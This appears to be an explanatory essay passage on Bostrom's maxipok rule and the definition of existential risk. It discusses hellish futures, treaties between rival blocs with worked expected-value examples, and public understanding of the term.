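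None of this would matter much in practice if hellish futures were extremely unlikely, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues they are. If a life has negative value when the person living it would rather die than go on, the commenter says, then vast numbers of such lives are unlikely as long as people in the future can end their lives. The commenter allows one exception, in which someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat against altruists.

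This is a good reply if the people concerned are free and able to act. Bostrom hoped for something similar for humanity as a whole. He thought that we should ideally have enough wisdom not to end our existence by mistake, and the means to end it together in the fairly unlikely case that we decided to after long and careful deliberation.

But the worst futures will probably be ones whose victims have no such control. 80,000 Hours suggests that a perpetual dictatorship in which people suffer indefinitely could be worse than extinction, and a regime with total surveillance could prevent suicide as well as rebellion. The Foundational Research Institute retells a story from the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants a digital copy of a human mind to run someone's home. When the copy refuses, he speeds up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement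 while he waits a few seconds. She can't leave, and even if she could delete herself, he could restart her from a backup.

Other victims might be unable to understand the choice or tell anyone what they wanted. The talk mentions chickens in battery cages, whose lives many people think are so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. Billions of farm animals already live without any way to opt out, and nobody had to want them to suffer for this to happen. The first conscious AI systems might also be unable to communicate, so we could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Or an AI with some unrelated goal might create conscious "worker" programs that learn from pain, as we learn not to touch a hot plate, and it would have no reason to let them quit.

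A being could also suffer terribly and still want to live because evolution or a programmer had given it a strong fear of death. On the commenter's definition, its life would have positive value. The reply would then succeed only by assuming that a life can't be bad for someone who wants to continue it. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and suffering matter, would reject that assumption.

Even when people can leave, the outcome may not be okay. If everyone in a hellish future chose to die, civilisation would end, and its future from then on would be worth 0 instead of −10. Suppose this happened quickly in 90% of the cases where option B goes wrong. B would then carry an 8.1% risk of extinction and a 0.9% risk of the hellish future, and its expected value would be 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, still below A's 0.90. For B to be better, this would have to happen in about 99% of those cases.

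## Rival governments agreeing on what to prevent

The biggest decisions may fall to governments that distrust each other and disagree about which futures are good, whereas every example so far has had a single decision-maker. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks this counts in favour of the rule. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, the commenter says, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter fears that giving up the rule would push people towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group settles the outcome for everyone.

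This defence of maxipok depends on whether people who disagree can use the rule together, not on whether the rule always picks the best option.

### Can a rule of thumb be false?

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of what is right, which states what makes one action better than another, from a decision procedure, which is how people choose. For example, a ship's course is good if it reaches port quickly and safely, but a captain may do best by following a rule to stay two miles from the coast. The rule wastes an hour on some days, but that is no reason to drop it unless the captain has a better one.

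The counterexamples in the earlier sections show that maxipok fails as a criterion, but Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb "at best", "a prima facie suggestion". His reason was that there are other moral objectives besides preventing disaster. That lets someone break the rule to keep a promise, for example, but it doesn't cover cases where the rule is wrong about the impartial good, as it is in Strong World Government. *Beyond Existential Risk* also quotes him making a much less tentative claim, that for utilitarians of a certain kind, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

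Cotton-Barratt objects to calling a heuristic false, but thinks a claim he calls "strong maxipok" could be. It says that the heuristic applies so widely that nearly all impartial consequentialists should adopt it as a guiding principle. He accepts that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of this claim and that other people have relied on it. But he suspects MacAskill and Assadi of "a bit of a motte-and-bailey", which means arguing for an easy claim and then acting as if they had established a harder one. In his view, they refute their own very demanding version of maxipok and then conclude that people should do something else.

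He is right that there is a gap between the two claims, but they differ in kind as well as in strength. MacAskill and Assadi's precise version is about which actions are best, while strong maxipok is about which rule people should adopt, and either could be true without the other. Even if all the best actions prevented catastrophes, people might prevent more of them by following some other rule. Cotton-Barratt has argued against strong maxipok on these grounds, while roughly accepting Dichotomy. Conversely, if the best action improved the future in some other way, but nobody could identify it or no two governments could agree on it, maxipok might still be the best rule available even though the precise version was false.

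MacAskill and Assadi can reply that many people treat maxipok as more than a rule of thumb. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complained that it had come to resemble a principle of absolute validity, and knew of no rigorous argument for the change. MacAskill and Assadi can also accept Cotton-Barratt's standard, that a heuristic has to beat its rivals, and offer their 0.1% test for grand challenges as a rival. Cotton-Barratt correctly objects that they don't directly argue that the test would do better than maxipok, but nobody has shown that maxipok would do better either. Which one does better may depend on who is using it.

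### What two rivals could sign

Suppose two blocs, A and B, are competing for permanent control of the world. Each values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.05, and both value extinction at 0. They could agree to ban weapons that might kill everyone, although inspections would reduce A's lead. They could also add a ban on either side taking permanent control, which would leave them sharing the world, an outcome each values at 0.6. The figures are invented, and the threshold for an okay outcome is 0.1.

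| Arrangement | Extinction | A wins | B wins | Shared world | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0.515 | 0.325 |
| Weapons ban | 10% | 49% | 41% | 0% | About 0.511 | About 0.435 |
| Weapons ban and takeover ban | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If both blocs followed the survival-only rule, they would sign the weapons ban, since it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. This is the agreement the commenter hopes for. But under maxipok with the broad definition, A should refuse, because its chance of an okay outcome would fall from 50% to 49%. A would also refuse if it maximised expected value by its own standards. Making survival the treaty's stated aim wouldn't change this, because A would still care who wins.

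The wider treaty does better under maxipok. It would give each bloc a 90% chance of an okay outcome, so both should sign. The blocs disagree completely about whose victory would be a catastrophe, but each has reason to rule out the other's. So the broad definition doesn't have to prevent agreement. It also favours the wider treaty over the weapons ban, whereas followers of the survival-only rule would have no reason to prefer it.

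Maxipok can even make compromise easier than expected value does. If A had a 60% chance of winning without an agreement and B had a 20% chance, A's expected value would be 0.61, so it would do better to keep competing than to accept a treaty worth 0.54. Under maxipok, A should still sign, because the rule treats a shared world as no worse than victory. Ignoring differences between okay outcomes was a fault when one decision-maker chose between futures, but it helps here because neither side insists on outright victory. This depends on where each government sets its threshold for an okay outcome. If A set its threshold at 0.7, a shared world would count as a catastrophe, and A should reject both treaties.

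A takeover ban would also be hard to design. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several measures that might be part of one. Major treaties could lapse unless the parties reauthorised them, governments could temporarily ban the settlement of space, and no single country or company would dominate the institutions that govern human-level AI. Governments could adopt any of these without agreeing on which future is best. But a government with a shrinking lead would have good reason to resist delay, because delay helps whichever side is catching up. The commenter is therefore partly right that rivals would struggle to agree even on a procedure.

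The grand challenges test is less useful to the two blocs because it identifies questions that matter without giving rivals a shared aim. Shifting one percentage point of probability from B's victory to A's would raise A's expected value by 0.0095, or 1.8% of its value without an agreement, and would lower B's by 2.9%. Both changes are far above the test's 0.1% threshold, so both governments would count the contest for control as a grand challenge and then work against each other. The lack of a shared aim isn't a problem for a charity choosing what to work on, and MacAskill and Assadi wrote for altruists rather than governments.

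### When the rival's victory counts as a catastrophe

The broad definition becomes dangerous when a government applies it alone. Suppose A could start an arms race that would more than double the risk of extinction, to 48%, and leave A with a 51% chance of winning and B with a 1% chance. Under maxipok, A should start the race, because its chance of an okay outcome would rise from 50% to 51%. By A's own values this would be a small mistake, since expected value would fall from 0.515 to about 0.511. If A's leaders had misjudged B, and B's victory was worth 0.5, the race would reduce expected value from 0.65 to about 0.52.

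Under the narrow definition, A could not justify the race by calling it a way to prevent existential catastrophe. That is a strong reason to use the narrow definition in public, because governments often exaggerate how bad their enemies are.

Even without an arms race, governments using the broad definition would have to agree on what makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They call this approach undemocratic and philosophically weak. Arepo points out that a civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the sun died, but never spread through space, could count as having suffered an existential catastrophe. So if everyone came to believe that adding happy people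 doesn't make the world better, that change could itself be an existential catastrophe. Arepo rejects this belief but thinks the terminology shouldn't settle the question. A government whose people wanted to stay on Earth would be unlikely to sign a treaty that put that future in the same category as human extinction.

Compliance with such a treaty would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and visit laboratories, but they can't measure how much of the future's value a new constitution has destroyed, or establish that the constitution will last forever. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* observes that discussions of existential catastrophe usually focus on fairly discrete events, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which fit the ordinary idea of a catastrophe. If a country gradually became impossible to reform, there might be no specific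 event that other governments could identify as a violation.

### What a treaty on extinction would leave out

Greaves pointed out that the narrow definition leaves out permanent dictatorships. In the example, the weapons ban halves the risk of extinction but raises B's chance of permanent control from 30% to 41%. A treaty that covered only extinction would permit B to take permanent control, however terrible its rule turned out to be.

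This gap may be smaller than it looks. Arepo argues that most supposedly permanent dystopias would keep humanity on Earth, where it would die out much sooner than if it had spread into space. Most of the lost value would then come from premature extinction, so the narrow definition could cover these cases if it counted extinctions that are far off. The two blocs could argue about whether a regime would shorten humanity's future without agreeing on whether the regime's way of life was good. But they would have to predict events thousands or millions of years ahead, and no inspector could check those predictions. Arepo also accepts that the argument fails for a dictatorship that spreads through space and lasts as long as the universe.

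### What the public means by "existential risk"

Governments already use the term "existential risk". In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) notes that Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, had met AI industry leaders to discuss existential risks, and that references to such risks had multiplied in policy reports. According to Hobson, researchers had until recently given little sustained thought to what the field's two core concepts, risk and security, mean.

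Polls on existential risk tend to be about extinction. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), pollsters asked people in the UK to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports an online survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. They tended to think their government should give more priority to preventing extinction. A politician could cite that result to support a policy against extinction, but it doesn't show whether the same people would accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid a permanent dictatorship.

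The public doesn't clearly support putting survival first. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how 2,507 people in two UK samples and one US sample judged human extinction. Participants thought it should be prevented, but didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. The paper attributes this largely to people's focus on the immediate deaths and suffering rather than on the lost future. People did judge extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopia. This suggests that many people share the concern behind the broad definition, that extinction is worse when it prevents a better future, but it doesn't show that they would agree on which future is a utopia.

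"The ordinary meaning of existential risk", by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, examines how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how that might inform lawmakers. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that studies how law can reduce existential risk, listed the paper as under review in its 2022 annual report.

How most people understand "existential risk" matters to lawmakers because courts often give an undefined word in a statute its ordinary meaning. If most people take the term to mean extinction, a law that uses it without defining it may not cover a permanent dictatorship, even if its drafters meant it to. But ordinary usage can't show that a technical definition is mistaken. In physics, someone holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and that definition isn't wrong just because most people would call it work. Even a clear survey result among English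 speakers wouldn't settle how to word a treaty that also had Chinese and Russian texts.

### Separate names for extinction and lock-in

One remedy is to stop using a single term for both problems. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* follows Cotton-Barratt and Ord in recommending "extinction risk" when people mean extinction. Arepo would ask separately how much future life there will be and how good it will be. MacAskill and Assadi would replace "minimize existential risk" with the advice to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur".

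Rival governments could make different kinds of agreement about extinction risk and lock-in. A treaty on extinction risk could ban particular weapons and experiments outright, while one on lock-in could require delays, expiry dates and shared control. The governments could agree to avoid irreversible decisions for now even if they had no hope of agreeing on how to improve those decisions.

They would still have to decide how much extra risk of extinction to accept to avoid a lock-in. The broad definition settles this in advance by counting both as equally bad, which gave bloc A a reason to start the arms race. With separate terms for the two, A's leaders would have to admit that they were accepting a 48% risk of extinction to keep B from winning, and other people could ask whether B was bad enough to justify that risk.
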